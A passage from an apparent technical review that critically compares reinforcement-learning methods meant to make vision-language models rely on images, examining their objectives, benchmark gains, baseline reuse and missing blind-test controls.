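Several groups keep all the questions and change the training objective so that an answer earns more reward when it depends on the image. Their models usually score one to six points higher on benchmarks than models trained with plain GRPO. But for the four best-documented methods, nobody has published a blind test of the finished model, with the images withheld, so it is unclear whether the extra points come from using the images.

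### Rewarding the difference a masked image makes

Wang and colleagues, whose classes of visual dependency appeared in the last section, also developed PAPO (perception-aware policy optimization). They sorted 200 wrong answers from a 3B model trained with GRPO by cause and attributed 67% to misreading the image, such as attaching the label x to the wrong side of a triangle.

For each response, PAPO compares its probability given the real image with its probability given a copy in which about 60% of the patches are black. Suppose the model writes that a side is 5 units long. If the token "5" has a probability of 0.6 with the diagram and 0.1 with the masked copy, the log of the ratio is ln 6 = 1.79. A word like "therefore" may have a probability of 0.9 either way, which gives a log ratio of zero. The expected log ratio over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,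 and PAPO adds it to the quantity that training maximises:

objective = GRPO objective + γ · KL(π_real ‖ π_masked) − η₁ · H(π_real) − η₂ · H(π_masked)

The weight γ is 0.01 or 0.02, and H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is.

The entropy terms protect against collapse, in which the model drifts into unrelated words and numbers in the middle of a solution. A KL divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep raising it without answering any better. When γ was 0.04, the 3B model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% under plain GRPO, and the entropy terms couldn't prevent it. The 7B model collapsed at 0.02 without them. Wang and colleagues noticed that entropy rose for both the real and the masked image during collapse, so they penalised both. They calculate the penalty from the probability of the response itself, so the masked-image term penalises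 the model when masking the image makes its response very improbable, which is what the divergence term rewards.

Masking 60% to 80% of the image worked best. A completely black copy gave smaller gains and led to faster collapse. The researchers suggest that using a black copy rewards attention to the image regardless of what the image shows.

They trained on ViRL39K and tested on benchmarks divided into general and vision-dependent groups. The table gives PAPO's gain as a percentage of the GRPO score, averaged over each group. The last column leaves out a benchmark of counting objects in computer-drawn scenes.

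| Model | General | Vision-dependent | Vision-dependent, without counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.6 | 8.8 | 11.5 |

(The published vision-dependent gain for the 2B model is 6.3%, apparently from comparing the averages instead of averaging the gains.)

The 8.0% gain is the paper's main evidence that PAPO helps most where the picture matters most. Two thirds of it comes from counting, where the 7B model's score rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. But a 7B model whose DAPO training collapsed scored 90.1% on the same benchmark. A PAPO run that collapsed because its entropy penalty was too weak scored 92.5%, and its average over all the benchmarks was still slightly above that of plain GRPO. Since collapsed models do this well at counting, the benchmark is weak evidence that PAPO improved perception. The 2B results are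 better evidence, because PAPO's gains on the other vision-dependent benchmarks are larger at that size.

The paper's largest gains, 17.5% overall and 19.1% on vision-dependent tasks, are relative to the DAPO run that collapsed. With its own entropy penalty, DAPO averaged 62.3%, only 0.9 points below PAPO.

A simpler change to GRPO also closes most of its gap with PAPO at 7B. Removing the penalty for drifting away from the starting model raised GRPO's average from 58.8% to 61.3%, while PAPO averaged 61.7% with the penalty and 61.5% without it. At 3B, PAPO still led GRPO by three points when neither had the penalty, so PAPO's divergence term seems to help the smaller model.

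To see where the gains came from, Wang and colleagues also looked at 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the image. The PAPO model got 41% of them right and still misread the image on 24%. But they chose these questions because GRPO had failed on them, so a second try by the same model would probably also have got some right. The count also leaves out images that PAPO misread and GRPO didn't.

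### Adding a noisy copy

A model could satisfy PAPO by reacting strongly to any change in the picture, including changes that don't matter. DVRP (differential visual reasoning policy), by Gao and colleagues, adds a pull in the other direction. It uses two altered copies of each image, one with black patches and one with random noise. Training raises the divergence between outputs for the real and masked images and lowers it between outputs for the real and noisy ones:

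objective = GRPO objective + λ₁ · KL(π_real ‖ π_masked) − λ₂ · KL(π_real ‖ π_noisy) − λ₃ · [H(π_noisy) + H(π_masked)]

The weights are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05. The method makes the noisy copy by mixing the image with random noise, as √(1 − β) · image + √β · noise, and β shrinks during training. The entropy terms stop the model from satisfying the noise term by becoming equally vague about every image. DVRP masks 60% of the patches for mathematics. For medical images it masks only 20% and uses weaker noise, because heavy damage can hide a small lesion.

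These are the average accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent:

| | Six general benchmarks | Four medical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.0 | 59.5 |
| GRPO | 62.0 | 70.4 |
| PAPO | 63.7 | 72.4 |
| GRPO with the masked copy only | 64.0 | 74.3 |
| GRPO with the noisy copy only | 63.0 | 73.0 |
| DVRP | 65.2 | 76.4 |

The separate effects of the two copies are uncertain because another table in the paper gives different figures. In that table, masking alone and noise alone each average 65.2% on the general benchmarks and match the full method on each one.

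The comparison with the baselines has a bigger problem. Gao and colleagues say they retrained all the baselines, but all six of their general-benchmark scores for PAPO at 7B are within 0.1 points of those in the PAPO paper. Four of the six scores for GRPO are also that close, as are five of the six for DAPO, which include scores from the run that Wang and colleagues describe as collapsed. Separate training runs rarely agree so closely, and a collapse is very unlikely to repeat to within a tenth of a point.

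If the baseline scores came from the earlier paper, DVRP had two advantages unrelated to images. It trained for three passes over the data instead of two, and it trained without the drift penalty. Removing that penalty alone improved GRPO by 2.5 points in the PAPO experiments, which is most of DVRP's 3.2-point lead over GRPO on general benchmarks.

The same doubt affects their blind tests of the GRPO model. If its score with images belongs to another group's model, the small drop without images is a difference between two models, and is weak evidence of how much either one uses the image.

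### Subtracting the text-only prediction

Huang, Dai and colleagues, in *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO*, a 2025 conference paper, leave the objective as it is and correct the model's predictions at test time. At each step of an answer, they run the model with and without the image. Each run gives a logit for every possible next token, which is the score that the model converts into a probability. They then push the result away from the text-only prediction:

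corrected logit = logit with image + γ · (logit with image − logit without image)

One of their examples has three points A, B and C on a circle with centre O. Angle AOB is 110°, and the question asks for angle ACB. In the usual textbook figure, C lies on the longer arc, so the answer is half of 110°, or 55°. In this diagram, C lies on the shorter arc, so the answer is 125°. The model answered 55° before the correction and 125° after.

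Some invented probabilities show how this can happen. Suppose the model gives 55° a probability of 0.5 with the diagram and 0.8 without it, and gives 125° a probability of 0.4 with the diagram and 0.1 without it. Without the correction, the model would choose 55°, even though the diagram makes 125° four times as likely as the text alone did. With γ at 0.8, the value the researchers use, the correction makes 125° about 3.5 times as likely as 55°.

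The correction raised average accuracy over seven sets of geometry questions from 37.6% to 38.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 40.9% to 42.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The gains are small, but both models improved on all seven sets. A correction that is too strong lowers accuracy. On the set the researchers used to compare strengths, the 7B model scored 45.6% with no correction, 46.7% at γ = 0.8 and 44.7% at γ = 1.6.

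Most of the improvement comes from a change in training that has little to do with images. When every response to a question is wrong, Hint-GRPO gives the model the first part of a worked solution and lets it finish. This raised the 7B model's average from 33.9% to 37.6% and the 3B model's from 36.8% to 40.9%. The hints may weaken the model's incentive to use the image, since worked solutions in geometry often begin with facts read off the diagram.

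Turning multiple-choice training questions into fill-in-the-blank ones also raised plain GRPO's accuracy by about four points on three of the sets. This change to the data helped more than the correction did.

Huang and colleagues justify the correction by showing that accuracy without images rises during ordinary GRPO training. They take this as a sign that the model is learning to ignore images. But accuracy without images would also rise if the model got better at algebra, as the blind-training experiments showed.

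### Rewarding a written description

Other methods make the model write down what it sees before it reasons. Visionary-R1 (2025) trains a model to write a caption, then its reasoning, then an answer. According to Li and colleagues, Visionary-R1's training signal comes from a separate text-only language model. They tested the released 3B model on seven benchmarks, where it averaged 33.9%, against 35.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B without this training. This isn't a fair test of the method, because Visionary-R1 had different training data and Li and colleagues could not retrain it.

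Vision-SR1 uses the model being trained as the judge. In the first pass, the model receives the image and the question and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. In the second pass, the same model receives the question and its own description, but no image, and answers again. Each pass earns a reward if its answer is correct. GRPO computes separate advantages for the two passes, and the loss weights them equally.

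The researchers also trained the same models on the same 47,000 questions with the answer reward only. Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent, was:

| Model | Untrained | Answer reward only | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The description reward adds 1.5 to 3.5 points in a fair comparison on the same data, but this gain doesn't show that the descriptions become more accurate. The second pass includes the question, so a model that can answer from the question alone will earn the reward with any description, even an empty one. The model can also put the answer itself into the description. Or it can describe the figure it expects, such as a standard textbook circle, which will often lead to the right answer because most textbook figures are standard.

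The published loss raises a further doubt because it applies the second pass's advantage to the tokens of the second response, which are the reasoning and answer that the model writes without the image. If the code follows the equations, the "visual" reward trains the model to reason from a description, and only the ordinary answer reward affects how it writes the description. The results partly fit this reading. On a set of text-only mathematics problems, the 7B model scored 68.2% after training with the answer reward alone and 70.8% with Vision-SR1, but the untrained model scored 73.4%.

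Li and colleagues measure shortcuts by how often a model answers correctly despite giving an inadequate description. They count a description as inadequate if Gemini-2.5-Flash can't reach the right answer from it and the question. The description reward lowered the reported average rate from 10.4% to 9.4% at 3B and from 10.1% to 9.8% at 7B. These averages don't match the seven benchmark rates listed beside them. The simple average of those rates at 7B is 8.7% both with and without the reward, so the reward made no clear difference at that size.

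The measure also misses some shortcuts and wrongly flags some answers that relied on the image. If Gemini can answer from the question alone, even a useless description will pass. If the model leaves a detail out of its description but looks back at the image while reasoning, its correct answer counts as a shortcut.

The ViLP benchmark gives more direct evidence. It pairs questions with images that fit or contradict the expected answer, which penalises reliance on language priors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.1% before training, 51.3% after ordinary RLVR with the answer reward, and 52.6% after Vision-SR1. Ordinary RLVR produced most of the gain, which is hard to reconcile with the view that RLVR necessarily teaches models to ignore images.

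Sharif, Hossain and Ng (2026), in *From Sight to Insight*, compared six reward functions on visual puzzles such as mazes and clock faces. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,000 generated puzzles and tested it on 900 others. The best function rewarded a description, reasoning, rechecking and a correct answer. It raised accuracy from 10% to 15.56%, a gain of 5.56 percentage points that the paper reports as 5.56%.

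Rewarding only correct answers gave 15.11%, or four fewer puzzles solved out of 900. Rewarding visual descriptions within the reasoning did worse, at 13.33%. The description rewards measure how much unique content a description contains, not whether it is true, so a long, varied but wrong description would earn as much as an accurate one. The results give little reason to prefer description rewards to a plain answer reward.

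### Why a larger difference isn't better reading

PAPO and DVRP treat the difference between a model's outputs with a real image and with a masked one as a sign that the model uses the image. This difference shows that the image has some influence, but a model can be strongly influenced by an image it misreads.

Like the filter in *VisualFLIP*, the divergence does not measure whether the image moves the model towards the right answer. If the model favours no month when the chart is masked, then reading the real chart correctly and giving June a probability of 0.9 gets no more reward from this term than misreading it and giving May 0.9.

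The GRPO part of the objective is supposed to correct this by rewarding June and not May. But PAPO adds the divergence term to every response, right or wrong. When every response in a group is wrong, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, but the divergence term still rewards the model for basing its answers more heavily on the image. The DAPO version of PAPO avoids this by skipping groups whose responses are all right or all wrong.

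Wang and colleagues' approximation has a related weakness. For each response they calculate r − ln r − 1, where r is the probability with the real image divided by the probability with the masked one. This term is zero when r = 1 and positive otherwise. It is 0.31 if the real image doubles the probability of a response and 0.19 if the image halves it. A model can therefore be rewarded for a response that the real image makes less likely.

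PAPO's objective also rewards dependence on the image when a question can be answered without it. A good chemist would give the same answer to the ammonia question described earlier with or without the picture, and PAPO would give that answer no credit for using the image. To check for harm, the researchers added images of random noise to a benchmark of text questions. At 7B, PAPO scored 50.6% and GRPO 50.8%, so the extra term did not make the model noticeably easier to distract.

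### Testing the finished models

The clearest evidence for these methods would be a blind test of the trained model, compared with the same test of a model trained by plain GRPO, along with a matched blind-training run. The papers report the following:

| Method | Image-removal test of its own trained model | Matched blind training |
|---|---|---|
| PAPO | none | none |
| DVRP | none, only of the GRPO and DAPO baselines | none |
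| Text-debiased Hint-GRPO | none, only during plain GRPO training | none |
| Vision-SR1 | none, but a judge's shortcut rate and ViLP | none |

Deleting the images wouldn't be an equally good test for all four. PAPO and DVRP train a model to respond differently when it sees black patches, so it should lose more accuracy on a black image than a GRPO model does, even if it reads real images no better. An image-swap test avoids the familiar black patches, but a more sensitive model will also follow a wrong image more readily, which raises its visual reliance score too. Counterfactual pairs are a better test, since the model must read both images correctly to score.

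The Hint-GRPO correction can't be tested by deleting the image, because its two predictions are then identical and the correction is zero.

For blind training with PAPO, mismatched images are a more informative control than blank ones. Masking a blank image removes no information, so the divergence term has almost nothing to reward and PAPO becomes close to plain GRPO. If a geometry question comes with a random photograph, PAPO still rewards the model for responding differently to the photograph and its masked copy. If the model improved as much as it does with the right images, the gain would have to come from some other effect of PAPO's extra terms, such as steadier training.

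Vision-SR1 needs a check that takes less compute, such as running the second pass with an empty description. The share of rewards that the model still earns does not depend on its description.

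## Can tasks be built so that only looking earns the reward?

Another option is to keep ordinary GRPO and write questions that a model can't answer without the picture. Ye and colleagues did this with computer-drawn coordinate plots. Over 100 training steps, a 7B model's accuracy at finding a described point and reading its position rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. When the researchers compared models at step 30, copies trained on grey canvases showed none of the improvement.

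### One scene, three questions

A short program defines each scene as a set of labelled points with known coordinates and uses them to generate questions and exact answers. It also draws a second version of each scene with one change. In the pair described earlier, the lowest of eight points, K8, moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the answer to a question about its x-coordinate changes from −1 to 6.

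Three versions of the question ask for that coordinate and give different amounts of help:

| Version | What the model is given | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | the name K8 and an arrow pointing to it | read the value |
| Named | the name K8 | find the label, then read the value |
| Relation | "the point with the smallest y-coordinate" | work out which point that is, find it and read the value |

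A separate identification question asks only for the label of the lowest point, which is K8 in both twins.

The set contains equal numbers of three kinds of pair. In target-stable pairs, such as the K8 pair, the same point fits the description in both pictures, but its position changes. In target-switch pairs, a different point fits the description in the second picture. In invariance pairs, the picture changes in a way that doesn't affect the answer, and a model that reads plots properly should ignore the change.

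Each twin is a separate training question with its own group of five responses, and the model gets the usual reward for a correct answer in the right format. The pairing takes effect across the whole training set, since a model that ignores the picture and answers −1 to both K8 scenes gets one right and the other wrong.

Ye's group built the training set from 720 scenes with 8 or 12 points. They used each scene's relation question and identification question with both twins, for a total of 2,880 prompts. They reserved the marked and named questions, and all scenes with 20 points, for testing.

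### Two conditions

The questions had to meet two conditions. The image had to raise the model's success rate (visual necessity), and the model had to sometimes succeed and sometimes fail when given the image (learnability).

To check both, the researchers compared the untrained 7B model's success rates with and without the image. Without images, it was right 0.3% of the time. The image raised its success rate by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 13 on a sample of ViRL39K questions. Of the constructed questions, 92.9% met both conditions. In the first training step with real plots, between 58% and 67% of the groups for relation questions contained both right and wrong answers.

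The 0.3% makes the questions look harder to guess than they are, because the blind model usually answers 0, which isn't one of the 14 possible coordinates. If the 14 values are equally common, a model guessing among them at random would be right 7% of the time, and about 31% of its groups of five answers would contain both a right and a wrong one. On a further set of 20-point scenes, every model scored between 6.9% and 7.8% without the image, close to what random guessing would score. The stronger protection is that questions with the same wording have many different answers, so no particular guess earns reward consistently.

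### What the model learned

Ye and colleagues set five thresholds for a fair test before they generated the final test scenes. One was that captions written without seeing the question should not be enough to answer it. Only the 20-point scenes met all five, so the main result comes from 200 relation questions about 100 of those scenes. The other question types used the same scenes. All figures are the percentage of questions answered correctly with real images at test, and each trained model comes from a single run.

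| Question | Untrained | Real plots, 30 steps | Grey canvases, 30 steps | Real plots, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 42.5 | 74.0 | 38.5 | 87.5 |
| Named | 62.0 | 90.0 | 68.0 | 95.0 |
| Marked | 61.0 | 82.0 | 64.0 | 89.0 |
| Identification | 82.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 98.5 |

The 45-point gain on relation questions has an interval from 36.5 to 54.0, and a run with another random seed ended at 89.5%. The model also improved on marked and named questions, which it never saw in training. After training, it got both twins right in 40 of 50 target-stable pairs, up from 14.

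The training reward passed 97% of its maximum by step 13, but accuracy on new scenes with 12 and 20 points kept rising until about step 75. A developer who stopped training when the reward levelled off would have missed much of this improvement.

Some of the gain came because the model got better at identifying which point the question meant. For 35 of the 200 questions, the untrained model couldn't name the right point, and it answered 5 of them correctly. After 30 training steps on real plots, it answered 22 of them correctly. On the other 165 questions, its correct answers rose from 80 to 126.

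The wording of the relation question did not matter much. In three more runs, the researchers trained the model on named questions and identification questions, but never on the full task. These runs still scored 69.5% to 72.0% on relation questions. That is about 4 points below runs trained on relation questions, and the interval for the difference includes zero. The model could evidently combine the two skills without practising the combination.

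### Was it the pictures?

When the researchers replaced the test images with grey canvases, every trained model in the main comparison scored 0 out of 200 on the 20-point relation questions. The score was exactly zero partly because the models tended to answer "0", but they clearly needed the plots.

The more important control is to train on grey canvases instead of real plots. This lowered accuracy on relation questions by 0.5 to 7.5 points across four seeds, and in every seed accuracy was 33.5 to 38.0 points higher after training on real plots. On Geometry3K, by contrast, blind training had recovered about half of the gain from ordinary training for the 3B model and nearly four fifths for the 7B model.

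A blind model can still practise on the text of a geometry problem, or of the physics problems Xiang and colleagues used, but a coordinate question without its plot gives it nothing to work on. A blind share near zero is therefore good evidence that a task trains a model to look, but it also means the task trains little else.

The grey control earned almost no reward for correct answers (2% to 5% at step 30). It lacked both the pictures and the feedback, so we can't use it to determine whether a model that gets plenty of feedback would learn to read plots anyway. The caption experiment described earlier tested this case. Models that received a caption with each plot earned nearly full reward, but on plots without captions they gained only 12.0 points, against 32.3 for the matching runs.

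The gap also appeared on named-point pairs from an older test set, where the captioned runs gained 4.3 points on average and the ordinary runs gained 12.5 to 15.4. The untrained model could answer only 58.0% of 8-point questions and 44.5% of 12-point questions from the captions, which probably explains why the captioned models still learned something about reading plots.

Shortcut-taking may not explain the whole gap. The captioned runs started with more than half of their answers correct, compared with about a third in the ordinary runs, so their groups would have become all-correct sooner, leaving GRPO less to reinforce.

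### Mixing in ordinary questions

Few developers would train a general model on coordinate plots alone, so Ye and colleagues mixed them with ViRL39K questions. Every run lasted 30 steps and used 7,200 prompts. The gains below come from the 20-point scenes used to monitor training, so they differ slightly from those above. The last column gives accuracy on 4,239 ViRL39K questions held out of training in every run.

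| Constructed share of the prompts | Gain on relation questions (points) | Accuracy on ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 50.9 |
| None | −1.0 | 54.8 |
| One third | +27.5 | 51.9 |
| Two thirds | +27.0 | 52.2 |
| All | +33.0 | 41.9 |

When one third of its training questions were constructed, the model got 83% of the full gain in reading plots. It also kept its scores on MathVista (69.6%, against 68.2% for the untrained model) and BLINK (54.7%, against 53.6%).

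Training on constructed questions alone lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 9 points, and lowered MathVista to 53.2% and BLINK to 45.7%. Nearly all of the loss on ordinary questions was on multiple choice, where the trained model scored 32.5% and the untrained model 64.0%. The constructed set has no multiple-choice questions, so training may have weakened the model's tendency to choose an option more than its ability to solve the problems.

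The mixtures also had a drawback, though a smaller one. Over 30 steps, ordinary training raised accuracy on ordinary questions by 3.9 points, while the one-third mixture raised it by 1.0. The mixture therefore preserved the model's starting ability on these questions but gave up most of the gain from ordinary training.

Each mixture had a single run. In the runs on constructed data alone, accuracy at step 30 varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The 6-point lead of the fully constructed run is therefore probably real, but the half-point difference between the two mixtures is too small to distinguish from variation between seeds.

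The order of the training material might also matter. The one-third run trained on 2,400 constructed prompts and reached 74.5% on relation questions, while the fully constructed run had reached only 67.5% after the same number. The ordinary questions may have helped, or the model may have benefited from three times as many updates, and the experiment can't separate the two.

### How far the skill reaches

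Training on the constructed set transferred well to other coordinate plots. On 600 named-point pairs the researchers had built earlier for testing, the 7B model's pair accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. At step 30, training with real plots had raised accuracy by 16.2 points, compared with 0.2 points for training with grey canvases.

Results in other formats were weaker. On a separate set of plots with a marked value, pair accuracy rose from 67.3% to 70.7% in one run and 72.7% in another. On tables, the untrained model already scored 99.3%, which left little room for a gain. On a question type not used in training, which asked which point lies nearest to another, correct pairs rose from 19 to 33 out of 80 in scenes with five points, and from 22 to 28 in scenes with twenty. This task had no grey-canvas control.

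A second constructed set used three question templates. Four training configurations on it improved the model's reading of marked values by 15 to 23 points but did not improve its ability to locate named points. Requiring the image is therefore not enough to teach the model to search it. The model gets better at whatever step the reward depends on, and a question that marks the target does not require a search.

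All the trained models were from the Qwen2.5-VL family. The 3B version also improved, from 24.5% to 54.5% on 20-point scenes in 30 steps, whereas 100 steps on ViRL39K had raised it only to 33.0%. Gemma-3 and InternVL3 were tested but not trained on these scenes.

The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the vision tokens must already have contained the information about each point's position. This kind of training might not help with tasks that depend on details the encoder loses, such as a faint mark on a scan.

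Coordinate plots also make visual necessity easy to guarantee, because the program contains every fact in the picture. Photographs have no such record, but *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) shows one way to make pairs from them, though it trains a model to imitate another instead of using reinforcement learning. A model picks a wrong answer option that one small change to the photograph would make true, and an image editor makes that change. The editor succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, at a total cost of about 640 yuan. Before using such pairs in RLVR, one would still have to check that each edit made the new answer clearly right and the old one clearly wrong.

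### Other tasks that depend on the image

Other groups had already built training tasks around the image. In *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a photograph and a detailed caption of about 200 words in which GPT-4 has changed one phrase, for instance by giving an object the wrong colour. The model earns reward by quoting the changed phrase. After GRPO training on this task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score over eight benchmarks rose from 50.6% to 53.0%, and the 72B model's rose from 59.8% to 63.2%.

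A text-only shortcut is possible here, because a changed phrase may clash with the rest of the caption, or the model may learn which kinds of phrase GPT-4 tends to change. The researchers' test of 607 captions gives some reason to suspect the second. The trained 72B model gained 0.6 points overall. It improved by 10 to 14 points each on errors of colour, count, shape and material, but fell from 54.4% to 25.3% on errors about written text and from 28.4% to 17.3% on spatial errors. Wang's group attributes this to an imbalance in the training data, and a model that had learned to expect the common kinds of error would show this pattern.

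The reward rule may allow another shortcut because it doesn't penalise a model for copying extra words around the changed phrase. Unless the code limits the answer's length, a model could earn the reward by copying the whole caption. The gains on other benchmarks suggest that the trained models did more than copy captions. Testing the model on the captions alone would measure both shortcuts.

Jigsaw tasks are harder to solve from text alone. *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025) cuts up images, videos or 3D views, shuffles the pieces and rewards the model for giving the right order. If the order is random, the prompt contains no information about it, so a blind model can only guess. The trained 7B model improved on benchmarks of fine detail, spatial understanding and composition. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) found that models started at chance on two-piece puzzles and solved them almost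 perfectly after training, but did much worse on some larger puzzles.

According to Ye and colleagues, neither ViCrit nor Visual Jigsaw included a matched blind-training run. Their benchmark gains therefore can't show how much the models learned from the images. That control would be useful for a two-piece jigsaw, because a blind model is right half the time and nearly every group of five answers includes both right and wrong ones.

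*Same or Not?* (2025) has the same high rate of lucky guesses, because it rewards a correct yes or no on whether two pictures show the same individual object. Any imbalance in the labels would also reward a model that always gives one answer. In *MMRPT* (2025), the model restores words deleted from text accompanying an image. The researchers choose words that depend on the image, but the model may still be able to guess some of them from the surrounding sentence.

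Programs can also generate visual tasks in bulk. Alam, Chae and colleagues (2025) generate 25 types of puzzle from tiles, charts and shapes in *SPHINX*, and report that RLVR on them improves results on outside benchmarks. *TRON* (2026) has 520 environments that draw images from a hidden description. The largest of these collections, *Trace* (Alam, 2026), has 1,000 tasks. Training on 64,000 examples raised the average over 24 outside benchmarks by 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 4.1 points for the 7B model.

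Such collections have the advantage of covering a much wider range than Ye's coordinate plots. But generating the picture with a program doesn't guarantee that the answer can't be predicted from the question. If the answer to a counting task is usually between 3 and 6, a blind model will learn that.

### Rewarding a model for declining

Training can also make blind answers lose reward. *DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) gives the model three versions of each image: one intact, one with the evidence for the answer covered, and one with irrelevant areas covered. The correct reply to the second is "unknown". The third prevents the model from answering "unknown" whenever it sees a covered patch.

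One method trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and rewards it for answering "unknown" when the evidence is covered. Any other answer is penalized, and a correct one is penalized more. A lucky guess, which plain RLVR would reward in full, therefore gets the lowest reward. The rule also penalizes a model for working out the correct answer from the question text, so it suits only questions that need the image.

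The trained model declined 64.1% of the time when the researchers covered the evidence and 61.4% when they swapped in another image. Two other models trained to reason with images declined 33% to 46% of the time. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, which matters because the same Qwen model readily chose "Cannot determine" on grey images when Kancheti's group offered it that option.

The model's accuracy also rose on all 15 benchmarks in the main comparison with its untrained version. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the penalty, because the comparison run without it also lacked a separate reward for pointing to the right part of the image. The published comparisons include an image-swap test but no blind-training run.

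Rewarding only the final decision may not be enough. *HumblePRM* (2026) studies ambiguous images rather than missing ones. A model trained on outcome rewards declined to answer because of unclear visual evidence in 48.3% of cases, about the same as the untrained model's 48.7%. Rewarding each reasoning step raised this to 61.6%. The paper's explanation is that an outcome reward can't distinguish a model that misses the ambiguity from one that notices it and answers anyway.

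Supervised training has produced the largest reported change. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show each training question with its own image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer the first and decline the others. They also explain why ordinary supervised training doesn't produce this behaviour. For the best model that ignores images, the extra loss compared with the best model overall is

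H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the question already settles the answer, the difference is zero and training has no reason to prefer a model that looks. For a coordinate with 14 equally likely values that the plot settles, it is ln 14, or about 2.6.

Across 15 training runs on ten models, the method cut the rate at which models answered as if they had the right image from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, it also made models sometimes decline to answer when the image was valid. Across four runs of one model that differed only in random seed, this happened on 3.5% to 25% of questions.

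The trained models stopped inventing answers about blank images altogether, but recognizing a blank image takes little visual skill. Their remaining failures mostly involved images of the right type that didn't match the question, such as another patient's chest X-ray. A model has to read such an image to detect the mismatch.
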